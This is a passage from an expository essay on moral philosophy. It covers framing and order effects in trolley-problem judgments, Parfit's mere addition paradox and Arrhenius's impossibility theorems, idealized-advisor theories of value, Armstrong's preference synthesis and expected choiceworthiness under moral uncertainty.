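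In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for ways to reduce these effects. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were encouraged to think about other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. Neither the delay nor training in philosophy detectably reduced the effect. It was also no smaller among philosophers who considered themselves experts on these cases, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion.

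Philosophers were just as vulnerable to wording. In problems like the one about the disease, 79% of them chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% when they described how many would be saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. But this time the order of the cases didn't noticeably affect how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect: 59% did after Switch, and 62% after Push or a similar case. So there is stronger evidence that order changes people's verdicts than that it changes their principles.

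Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects of this kind on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that lures it towards him, but it will kill a fisherman on the way. Some people read that making the noise would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The difference in wording affected laypeople's answers but had no significant effect on philosophers'. Across all five cases together, however, both groups' answers changed significantly, and the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

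### How often wording changes the verdict

A statistically significant framing effect may still change only a few people's verdicts. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate how many. In one of the experiments she reviews, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who considered the stranger first, 88% thought it was worse to deceive the friend than the stranger, compared with 66% of those who considered the friend first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she infers that 22% of people would have given a different verdict if the order had been different.

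Demaree-Cotton applied this method to 30 significant effects from several studies. On average, 80% of people would have given the same verdict either way. She was replying to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that moral intuitions are too unreliable to trust without independent support. He thought a 45% chance of error would certainly be too high. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably enough to trust an intuition until we find a reason not to. She also points out that many of the experiments use strange and difficult dilemmas, and that wording may matter less when people have strong opinions.

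Demaree-Cotton's estimate may be too high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that we can't measure these effects accurately by comparing different groups of people. One reason is that changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Reversing the order might lead 30% of people to stop thinking it worse to deceive the friend and another 8% to start thinking so. The groups would then differ by only 22 points, although 38% of people had changed their minds. People may also face several influences at once. If each had an independent 20% chance of changing a verdict, three of them would leave only about half of verdicts unchanged (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but says nobody has studied how such influences combine.

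Even if her figure is right, it measures consistency, not accuracy. Someone who would give opposite verdicts on the same case under two wordings is wrong at least once, but people who give the same verdict both times may be wrong both times. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if it affected only a minority of them. One possible reason is that people usually can't tell which of their judgments it has affected.

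We also have to decide which influences count as errors. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of this research, notes that calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself a moral claim. In some experiments, participants judge whether "you" should sacrifice someone, and in others, whether "Jim" should. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the difference is irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

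### Unstable intuitions or conflicting ones

People could also change their answers at random. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren asked people to judge the same moral questions on different occasions. Judgments about sacrificing one person to save others were about as stable as judgments on two questionnaires about everyday morality. Changes of mind didn't easily explain the changed answers, so some of the variation may be like the small errors in the student's measurements.

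Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, distinguishes framing effects from priming effects. Psychologists once believed that priming people with a dirty desk or a hot cup of coffee could change their moral judgments, but many of those experiments failed to replicate. Framing effects have held up much better. Knobe says he has three intuitions about the disease problem: the certain option is right when the wording is about saving people, the gamble is right when the wording is about deaths, and the wording can't make a difference. These intuitions can't all be correct, but he has all three at once, and none of them goes away.

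Order effects might have a similar explanation. Someone may think that flipping the switch is fine, that pushing the man is wrong, and that the two acts are alike. The order in which they see the cases would then affect which of these beliefs they give up. If so, order effects reflect a stable conflict among the beliefs, and averaging more answers won't remove it. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an earlier study in which framing didn't affect people's intuitions about which features of a case were morally relevant. This also suggests that some intuitions are more stable than verdicts about particular cases.

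If intuitions are evidence of an independent truth, at least one of Knobe's three intuitions must be false. If they are evidence of what he would endorse on reflection, he will probably keep the one about wording, but that doesn't tell him whether to take the gamble. If they are all parts of his values, his values conflict. Discussing his study with Wiegmann, Horvath argued that bias matters even to people who think intuitions only reveal their own commitments, since it can stop them from seeing what those commitments are. That is true if the person already has a settled commitment, but if they don't, the wording may help to create one.

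### Where intuitions come from

In a debunking argument, a philosopher tries to discredit an intuition by explaining why people have it. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argued in 2005 that our ancestors lived in small groups where people could harm each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and so evolved a strong emotional reaction against such violence. On his account, we have no similar reaction to killing someone with a railway switch because our ancestors had no such switches. Singer thinks it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was available to our ancestors, and concludes that we should disregard the intuition that killing someone by pushing them is worse.

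Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist, supported a similar argument with brain scans. In 2001, he and his colleagues found that cases like Push produced more activity in areas of the brain associated with emotion than cases like Switch. Greene concluded that philosophers who believe in duties not to harm people, whatever the consequences, are often making up reasons for their emotional reactions.

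The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the brain scans add little to the argument. It depends on the claim that physical closeness doesn't matter morally, and that claim is itself an intuition. But experiments can still show which features people respond to. In one version in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, you pull a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor in front of the boxcar. This uses him as a means, as in Push, but without touching him. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average ratings were 5.3 for pushing him, 4.5 for dropping him and 3.7 for flipping the switch. So physical contact may explain about half of the difference between Push and Switch. Singer's argument seems to apply to that half, but the other half may reflect a distinction that people would defend on reflection.

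An earlier section covered Sharon Street's defense of the coherent Caligula's reasons. In 2006, she offered a more general argument. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people who cared for their children left more descendants than people who didn't. Street asks moral realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to the truth. If realists say that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks a better explanation is that caring for children helped people to reproduce whether or not it was good.

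Street concludes that we should reject realism, not that we should stop caring for our children. If what is valuable for someone depends on what they already value, their intuitions don't have to match anything independent, and their evolutionary origin isn't a problem. Makin similarly thinks that arguments about the origins of moral beliefs succeed only against people who treat intuitions as evidence. But these arguments could still affect someone who treats intuitions as evidence of their own reflective views. Ana, for example, might decide she no longer wants to care about something once she learns why she cares about it.

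Michael Huemer, a moral realist, replied in 2008 that evolution, culture and emotion don't distort all intuitions equally. They obviously influence our reactions to sex, violence and outsiders, but it is hard to see how believing that "better than" is transitive would have helped anyone reproduce. Huemer therefore thinks we should trust abstract principles like transitivity more than our reactions to particular cases, and revise our moral views accordingly.

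But we can't work out what is good from these formal principles alone. Ruth prefers less suffering and Cal prefers more, and both have transitive preferences. To show that Cal is wrong, Huemer also needs an intuition about suffering, and evolution provides a very plausible explanation of why people think suffering is bad.

### The mere addition paradox

Formal principles can also have disturbing results when we combine them with other plausible claims. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a paradox about adding people to a population. Suppose that a welfare of 0 is the level at which a life stops being worth living, and consider three populations:

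| Population | Welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 100 people at 10, and 100 others at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | The same 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, because the first 100 people are just as well off and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. So B can't be worse than A. If it were, A would be better than B and B better than A+, which would make A better than A+.

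We can repeat the process from B by adding 200 people at 3.2, then raising them and lowering the others until all 400 are at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and reduces everyone's welfare by a fifth. After 21 rounds, about 210 million people have a welfare of 0.09, and their lives are barely worth living. It seems to follow that this population, which we can call Z, is no worse than 100 people with excellent lives. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is a similar result, in which the huge population is better.

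Someone with preferential gaps can resist this version of the argument, because "not worse than" isn't transitive if some options are unranked. Nora's two swaps left her a dollar poorer, although she never swapped for a trip she thought was worse. Similarly, someone could think that no population in the series is worse than the one before it, but that Z is much worse than A.

Carlsmith gives a stronger version in which adding people also benefits everyone who already exists. Suppose that the first 100 people rise from 10 to 10.1 when the 100 at 4 join them. If this is better than A, and B is better still, then B is better than A by transitivity. Repeating the argument makes Z better than A, and gaps don't block this conclusion unless they lead us to reject one of the steps. Carlsmith adds that we can apply the argument to a single life by treating the 100 people as 100 years. We would then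 have to prefer an enormously long, barely worthwhile life to a short, wonderful one.

Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion. He thinks our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. Scope insensitivity gives this view some support, since people who hardly respond to the number of birds they could save probably can't imagine 210 million lives well either. The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the paradox by saying that if every set of principles leads to a terrible conclusion, he will stop following them and choose the smaller, happier world. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can force him to do otherwise. But if Alexander prefers A+ to A, B to A+, and A to B, he still needs some way to choose when all three are available.

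Whether Alexander is making a mistake depends on the role of his intuitions. A realist can say that his verdict about Z is false, as Huemer does. But if that verdict is part of his values, the argument shows only that he can't satisfy all of them, not that he should give up the verdict about Z.

### Arrhenius's theorems

One might hope to avoid the paradox by rejecting one of its assumptions, such as the claim that adding happy people never makes things worse. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems that make this much harder. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* sets out the five conditions of his sixth theorem, which amount roughly to the following:

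- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then the equal population is better.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding them.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person can be worthwhile if it gives enough other people very good lives instead of barely good ones.
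- Weak Quality Addition: adding enough people with very good lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely good.
- Non-Elitism: bringing one person down slightly doesn't make things worse if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.

No transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions, which are weaker than Parfit's premises. None implies that adding a happy person is good, or even that it isn't bad, because Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition only compare different ways of adding people.

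Familiar theories therefore violate at least one condition. Ranking populations by total welfare violates Weak Quality Addition, since enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. Ranking them by average welfare violates Weak Non-Sadism. Adding one person at −10 to population A reduces the average from 10 to about 9.8, but adding 100 people at 4 reduces it to 7, so on this view it would be better to add the person with the terrible life.

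If we treat the five intuitions as evidence of an independent truth, at least one of them is misleading, however obvious it seems. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* considers a more radical conclusion, that no moral claims are true. If conditions like these are part of what "better" means, and nothing can satisfy them all, then perhaps nothing is better than anything else. But when Bertrand Russell showed that mathematicians' assumption that every property defines a set leads to a contradiction, most of them changed their assumptions about sets rather than conclude that there are no sets. We might similarly change our assumptions about what "better" means.

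Any utility function over populations yields a transitive ranking, so it has to violate one of the theorem's conditions. Someone who holds all five intuitions therefore can't have a utility function that agrees with all of them, even if there are only finitely many people.

### Moral indefinability

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggests that we may never find a theory that gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and is also simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions. He calls this "moral indefinability". If he is right, we will have to accept a flawed theory. It might leave some important questions unanswered, or contain a vague claim that becomes unacceptable however we make it precise. It might also use one set of principles when few lives are at stake and another when many are, with no good reason for switching at a particular number.

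Ngo mainly argues that our moral intuitions evolved because they helped people cooperate in small groups. Different and sometimes conflicting pressures shaped them, so they needn't form a consistent set of rules. They also evolved for choices very different from those philosophers now discuss, which may involve billions of people or extreme trade-offs. In the mere addition paradox, for example, we think on a small scale when we judge that adding a few happy people does no harm, but on a large scale when we judge that Z, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, is terrible. Singer also appeals to evolution, but he uses it to decide which intuitions to reject, while Ngo uses it to explain why we shouldn't expect the remaining ones to be consistent.

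Ngo also argues that many of our concepts have no exact boundaries. Nobody can say exactly when a large flat rock on legs becomes a table, or whether a virus is alive. Concepts such as contentment and boredom are probably no more precise, so a principle that tells us to promote contentment may have no definite answer for an unfamiliar kind of mind. If we define contentment precisely anyway, someone who maximizes it may look for extreme cases that fit the definition but lack what we cared about. Ngo proposes aiming for a world with many good things in it, without trying to maximize any one of them.

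Neither argument proves that no satisfactory theory exists. Conflicting evolutionary pressures could have left us with intuitions that we can reconcile by giving up a few of the weaker ones. A vague concept can also be precise enough for most choices. Arrhenius's theorems make Ngo's view more plausible because they prove that no theory can satisfy all five conditions, but we may not always find all five compelling.

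In the discussion of Ngo's proposal, one commenter pointed out that wanting a simple and non-arbitrary theory is also an intuition, and for some people a very strong one. The commenter has this intuition and said it helps motivate their efforts to do good. Ngo agreed, but replied that the intuition that suffering is bad can be just as strong and motivating, so people have to decide which to give up when the two conflict. The same commenter thought the word "ethics" is itself vague, because some people use it to mean caring about others, some to mean rules for cooperation, and some to mean deciding what to do with their lives. Calling the whole subject indefinable might hide disagreements that people could resolve.

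Another commenter asked how moral indefinability differs from the claim that morality is hard to define. The difference matters to someone trying to work out their own utility function. If morality is only hard to define, Ana might eventually discover how she ranks A, B and Z. If Ngo is right, several utility functions may fit her intuitions equally well, each violating a different intuition. She could still choose one of these functions, but her intuitions wouldn't show that she already held it.

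## Can reflection turn conflicting values into a definite standard?

Ana's intuitions leave several utility functions open to her, but she might narrow them down if she knew more and thought for longer. Some philosophers hold that people should value whatever improved versions of themselves would value, and they call the imagined improvement an idealization. If the improved Ana had a complete utility function, the actual Ana would have a definite standard to live by, even if her values are muddled now.

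A moral realist could also advise Ana to consult her improved self, as she might consult a doctor. But on this theory, things are valuable for Ana because her improved self would value them, not because her improved self detects values that exist independently of her.

### Four versions of the idea

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people acquainted with two options are the competent judges of which is better. Henry Sidgwick asked what someone would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Rosati (1995) calls the later theories of John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton "Ideal Advisor" views. She points out that they seem to provide a way to compare very different lives, even if nobody can consult the adviser.

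Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose a man avoids dogs because one bit him as a child. His desire to avoid them fails Brandt's test if it would fade as he kept recalling how seldom dogs bite.

Railton noted in 1986 that what a fully informed person wants for herself may not help anyone else, since she has no use for the map that a lost hiker needs. So he asked what she would want the hiker to want. On this view, as Shemmer states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, which reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk would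 make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids. Shemmer objects that an adviser can't want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, so she has to consider how I could rationally acquire it. What she could reliably tell me then limits what she can recommend.

The philosopher David Lewis held in 1989 that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wishes he had no craving therefore wants cigarettes without valuing them. On Lewis's theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Sobel notes that this requires us to imagine accurately, but not to know every truth.

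Yudkowsky's version is called extrapolated volition, and it is his account of which fixed function the word "right" refers to. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces it with a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring that, because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what you know. Yudkowsky extends a person's way of deciding in three directions:

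- More knowledge of facts and of what would follow from each option.
- More consideration of arguments. Someone who wants revenge on another family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.
- More knowledge of oneself, and to some degree more self-control. A campaigner against green shoes might stop if she saw how much of her zeal was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

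Arbital excludes influences that merely change someone's mind, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that "hacks" the brain. It proposes to distinguish these from valid arguments using conditions that the person would endorse. It also acknowledges that self-control raises the further question of which parts of a person should get to control the others.

### Which mistakes does the theory explain?

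If people should value whatever they now value, they can rarely be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith has collected cases in which people do seem to be wrong and idealizing their values explains why. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and would reject her passion if she understood this. Denny is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, but he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Ernesto's hand is trapped under a boulder, and he will die unless he cuts it off. He can't bear to do it, but he would want to if he could reflect calmly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't.

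Of these cases, the theory explains Alfred's mistake best. He wanted to make a conscious animal happy, and he was wrong about whether he was doing so. Like the man who mistook petrol for gin, he needs facts rather than new values. Carlsmith thinks Alfred's case is the only one that is straightforwardly a mistake about means, and that the theory may appeal to people partly because they assume the other cases are just like it.

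It seems right to most of us that Denny should not buy the piano and that Ernesto should cut. But we reached these verdicts by choosing a different improvement for each man, having Denny feel more and Ernesto feel less. If Denny considered his choice with complete detachment, he might buy the piano, and if Ernesto vividly imagined the knife, he might refuse to cut. To apply the theory to a case where we don't already know what we think, we need a reason to choose one improvement over the other.

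### Can one adviser know what every life is like?

It may be impossible to have full information in the form the theory requires. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. The adviser has to rank all the lives Ana could lead, but if some experiences can be understood only by having them, descriptions alone aren't enough to rank those lives well. The adviser would have to live them herself, and Sobel considers two ways she could do this.

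She could live these lives one after another and remember them all. But then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After hundreds of them, she could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody.

Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then come to each one fresh, but her verdicts might conflict. She might prefer a monk's life while living as a monk and a gambler's while living as a gambler. If all the memories came back at the end, she would have to compare the lives from some point of view, and no single point of view seems to do justice to both. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits the theory removes play a fundamental part in how we come to value things. Rosati raised a related worry about the adviser's personality. What people take from an experience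 depends on what they are like, and it isn't clear what someone who had absorbed every experience would be like, or why Ana should defer to her.

*Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online outline of Sobel's argument, collects some replies. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing lives in pairs and using a points system to deal with ties and circles, and accepted that the ranking would be rough. Anton Tupa argued that the adviser doesn't have to take up the point of view of each life, because she could know what a life is like without sharing its outlook.

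In the discussion of that outline, one reader said he could judge that a day spent with a good book is better than a day spent being attacked by baboons. Another replied that he could also tell that a program whose only instruction is "halt" will halt, but this doesn't refute Turing's proof that no procedure can decide this for every program. Both points seem right. Sobel's argument gives Ana no reason to doubt her adviser about baboons, and little reason to doubt her about the diaries, since the two histories differ in only a few experiences. But it does cast doubt on a complete ranking of lives. A third reader accepted this, and suggested that if some of Ana's equally well-informed selves recommend one life and some another, neither life ranks above the other. That would produce a set of utility functions, like Nora's, rather than the single function the original claim requires.

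### Why should a subjectivist idealize at all?

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch objected to the theory with an analogy to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and you would have no reason to change the battery. Similarly, improving Ana makes sense if she is trying to detect an independent truth about value. A subjectivist, who thinks Ana's attitudes make things valuable for her, seems to have no reason to prefer the improved Ana's attitudes to the ones Ana has. The improvement gives more plausible verdicts, but Enoch thinks adding it for that reason is ad hoc.

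Sobel replies that the adviser does have an independent truth to get right, namely what each option would really be like. A company that wants to know which flavour of ice cream you like best might have you rinse your mouth between samples, change the order of the flavours, and keep the testers from knowing which flavour is which. These precautions ensure that you are responding to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste you used that morning. They don't presuppose that there is a flavour you ought to like. If you want an option only because you misunderstand it, then in a sense you want the option as you falsely imagine it.

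Enoch also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, since they want a person's good to suit that person as they are. Sobel doesn't think the improved desires need be alien to anyone. If you would love butter pecan ice cream after one taste, it suits you already, and it's normal to ask locals where to eat. Enoch restated his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, stressing that these theorists let only some of our responses determine value. He had already conceded in 2005 that his argument is much weaker against subjectivists who admit that ordinary talk about value presupposes realism and who offer their theory as a replacement.

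Sobel's reply provides a good reason to give the adviser accurate information. It helps with Alfred and perhaps with Denny. But Harriet may know exactly what her colleague's suffering would be like, and her wish not to want it isn't information about it. Subjectivists need some other reason to remove her cruelty or to make anyone's values consistent.

### Who chooses the improvement?

Carlsmith sees three ways to decide which improvement counts, and finds a problem with each.

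We could specify the procedure without referring to the person's attitudes. The most natural candidate is full information, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But no human brain could hold it all. Carlsmith imagines an improved version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien. If we expanded an ant's mind in the same way, few people would think the result had much authority over what the ant should want.

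If facts can't tell Ana what to want for its own sake now, having all of them won't resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. She might aim for reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her principles and her judgments about cases until they agreed. But she could reach different equilibria depending on whether she gave more weight to simple principles or to her judgments about cases. A realist can recommend the weighting that is more likely to lead to the truth. Subjectivists can't, because on their theory the procedure makes its result correct, so their choice of weighting is arbitrary without some further justification.

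We could instead let each person reflect in whatever way they now think best. But Ana may be as conflicted about how to reflect as she is about the diaries, and her answer may depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. Harriet has a cruel desire and a desire to be rid of it, and it isn't obvious why the second should win just because it is about the first. This approach also makes people infallible about procedures. If Ana endorsed a method of reflection and then found that it would make her stop caring about her friends, she could reasonably take this as evidence against the method. Some people would also endorse a method that made their present prejudices permanent.

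The remaining option is to say that the right procedure is the one an idealized Ana would choose. This is circular until we say how to idealize her. We could require only that someone who went through the procedure would endorse having done so. But a brainwasher could meet this requirement by turning Ana into a devotee of paperclips and making her grateful for the change. We could add a committee to check each step, such as ten copies of Ana who each think about it for a thousand years. Then we would have to explain why there should be ten copies rather than a hundred, and who checks the committee.

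### Two books

A simple model shows how each of two procedures can be acceptable by its own standards. Suppose Ana must either burn her friend's diaries unread, as she promised, or give them to his daughter. Let w be the weight she gives to the promise, and 1 − w the weight she gives to comforting the daughter. Burning the diaries is worth 10w to her and giving them away is worth 10(1 − w). At present w is 0.5, so she is torn.

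She plans to read a novel about keeping faith with the dead and a treatise arguing that we can help only the living. The novel will move w halfway to 1, unless w is below 0.3, in which case she will find it sentimental and w won't change. The treatise will move w halfway to 0, unless w is above 0.7, in which case she will find it cold and w won't change.

| | Before reading | After one book | After both books |
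|---|---|---|---|
| Novel first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Treatise first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If she reads the novel first, she will burn the diaries, because burning them will be worth 7.5 to her and giving them away only 2.5. If she reads the treatise first, the figures are reversed and she will give them away. Either way, she ends up with the same information and has made no logical mistake, and rereading the books won't push her towards the other view.

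The improved Ana will also approve of the order in which she read the books, so her answer about which one she should have read first will depend on which one she did read first. If she started with the novel, she will say that it helped her see what the treatise leaves out, and if she started with the treatise, she will say that it prepared her to resist a tear-jerker.

### Hoping that reflection converges

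Carlsmith accepts that these problems might not arise for a real person. Perhaps everyone who reflects for long enough reaches the same place, whatever order they do it in. A small change makes the model behave this way. Suppose that Ana's views become harder to shift with each book, so that the first moves her halfway to its conclusion and the second only a third of the way, however strongly she leans. If she starts with the novel, w goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and back to 0.5. If she starts with the treatise, it goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and back to 0.5. The order no longer matters, but she is still as torn as she was before reading either book.

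It is an empirical question whether real people resemble the first model or the second, and nobody has observed a person at the end of ideal reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases depend on which case they see first, which gives some reason to expect path dependence. But those philosophers spent minutes on the cases, and longer reflection might remove such effects or add to them.

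If Ana has no firm view, she should plausibly act as if reflection converges. If it does, she gains by deferring to it, and if it doesn't, no answer is better than any other and she loses nothing. But suppose she is already certain that she should keep her promise, and reading the treatise first would change her mind. If nothing makes the Ana who reads the treatise first more authoritative than she is now, then deferring to that Ana means giving up something she cares about for an arbitrary result.

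### Verdicts that most improved selves share

We could also accept that there are many improved Anas and follow them wherever they agree. Neither of the two improved Anas in the first model, for example, would read the diaries out of curiosity. Carlsmith similarly doubts that many of his possible improved selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. He thinks the world any of them would create might well be better, by his own standards, than the one he would create without further thought. He would then be mistaken to ignore them, even if nothing favours one over the rest.

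When only most of the improved Anas agree, it is harder to say what to do, because we have to decide how to count them. Suppose Ana finds a second novel that has the same message as the first and affects her in the same way. She can now read the three books in six orders. The four that begin with a novel lead her to burn the diaries, and the two that begin with the treatise lead her to give them away. The second novel has created a majority for burning, though it contains no new argument. We could avoid counting by requiring all the improved Anas to agree, but then a few strange ones could prevent almost any verdict.

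### Reflection without a final authority

Carlsmith responds by no longer treating his improved self as the definition of what he should value. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how his actions affect people. He trusts its advice because it sees other people's lives as vividly as his own. If the ghost built a civilization of copies and altered their minds, he would trust it less as it became harder to understand, and he would eventually have to decide whether to keep listening. A friend was distressed that his own improved self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only one more fact for him to respond to.

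On this view, reflection can still correct Alfred's mistake, and Ana can use it to discover which of her values are firm. But where her values are unsettled, she has to create an answer, and Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice could be more than arbitrary. The view also lacks part of what made the theory attractive, because if Ana's choice creates the standard, no one, including her, can say that she chose wrongly by that standard.

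A moral realist can instead use reflection to find values that don't depend on it. Realists then have a good answer to Enoch's question about why we should improve the watch. In the example of the two books, they can say that at least one of the improved Anas is wrong. But since both have read everything and are confident, a realist also has to explain how either Ana could find out whether she is wrong.

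### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's values, proposed another approach in 2019. He wanted AI designers to be able to construct a utility function from a person's current values, without waiting for the end of a long reflection that might turn that person into somebody else.

His main inputs are partial preferences. These are comparisons people make in their own thoughts, usually between situations that differ in one or two respects, with everything else in the background. "It would be better if she didn't cry" is an example. He would also collect preferences about preferences, such as Harriet's wish to be less cruel, and about what kind of person to be. People haven't thought about most situations, so he would add their answers to hypothetical questions, which should be short enough not to change the values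 they are meant to reveal.

The next step is to identify what each preference refers to in the world, put the preferences on a common scale and give each a weight. Where they conflict, the stronger ones count for more. Preferences about preferences can change the weights of other preferences and how they are combined. The result should be a single utility function that extends to unfamiliar situations, and Armstrong would check that following it wouldn't lead to disaster.

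Suppose Ana's preference for keeping her promise has a strength of 6 and her preference for comforting the daughter has a strength of 8. She also wishes that other people's tears moved her less. If this wish halves the strength of the second preference, she should keep the promise, by 6 to 4. If it reduces that strength by a quarter, the two preferences tie at 6, and if it reduces it by a tenth, she should comfort the daughter, by 7.2 to 6. Ana's wish doesn't specify the size of the reduction, so whoever designs the synthesis has to supply a rule for setting it.

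Armstrong also makes choices at several other points. He decides what counts as a preference, whether to measure its strength by how intensely someone feels it or by what they would give up for it, and how long a hypothetical question may be. He would leave many of these decisions to the person's own preferences about the procedure, but those can conflict, and then he needs a default. He is looking for an adequate utility function, which the person could live with and which respects most of what they care about, and he doesn't claim that there is one true function for the synthesis to recover. This aim is more modest than that of the theory of ideal advisers, and it seems more achievable. But two designers could construct different adequate functions for Ana, so that she should burn the diaries according to one and give them away according to the other.

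### Acting before reflection ends

Ana has to do something with the diaries before anyone completes a synthesis or an ideal reflection. Many philosophers would treat her as morally uncertain. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

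Their default proposal resembles expected utility. The choiceworthiness of an option according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Alice should multiply each theory's figure for an option by her credence in the theory and add up the results:

EC(A) = Σ P(T) × C(A, T),

where P(T) is her credence in theory T and C(A, T) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to T.

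Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a lottery winner who can give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which values giving to the charity at 1,000 and giving to the family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts family first, which values them at 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and that of giving to the family is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. So she should give the money to the charity, even though she thinks the family-first theory is more likely. Cautious people treat a small risk of a car crash in the same way, and the same reasoning might lead someone who is fairly sure that eating meat is permissible to avoid it anyway.

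But the result depends on the units. Dividing all the impartial theory's figures by 100 changes only their unit, yet the charity then scores 28 and the family about 36, so the family should get the money. With the original figures, the charity should get the money as long as the winner's credence in the impartial theory is above about 2%. Makins notes that a theory with high enough stakes can dominate a decision even when the agent is almost certain it is false. Some moral codes don't provide numbers at all. The Ten Commandments forbid both lying and coveting, but don't specify how much worse one is than the other.

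MacAskill and colleagues use different methods when the theories provide less information. They rescale theories that specify how large the differences between options are but share no common unit, so that each theory's figures have the same variance, a standard measure of spread. With only two options, this rule always selects the one favored by the theory with the higher credence, so the lottery winner should help her family. The rule treats the theories equally, but it ignores the possibility that more is at stake according to one of them.

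Carr (2020), in *Normative uncertainty without theories*, wants to avoid comparing theories by averaging over hypotheses about value. But as the case of the animal's suffering showed, her answer can still depend on which unit we hold fixed.

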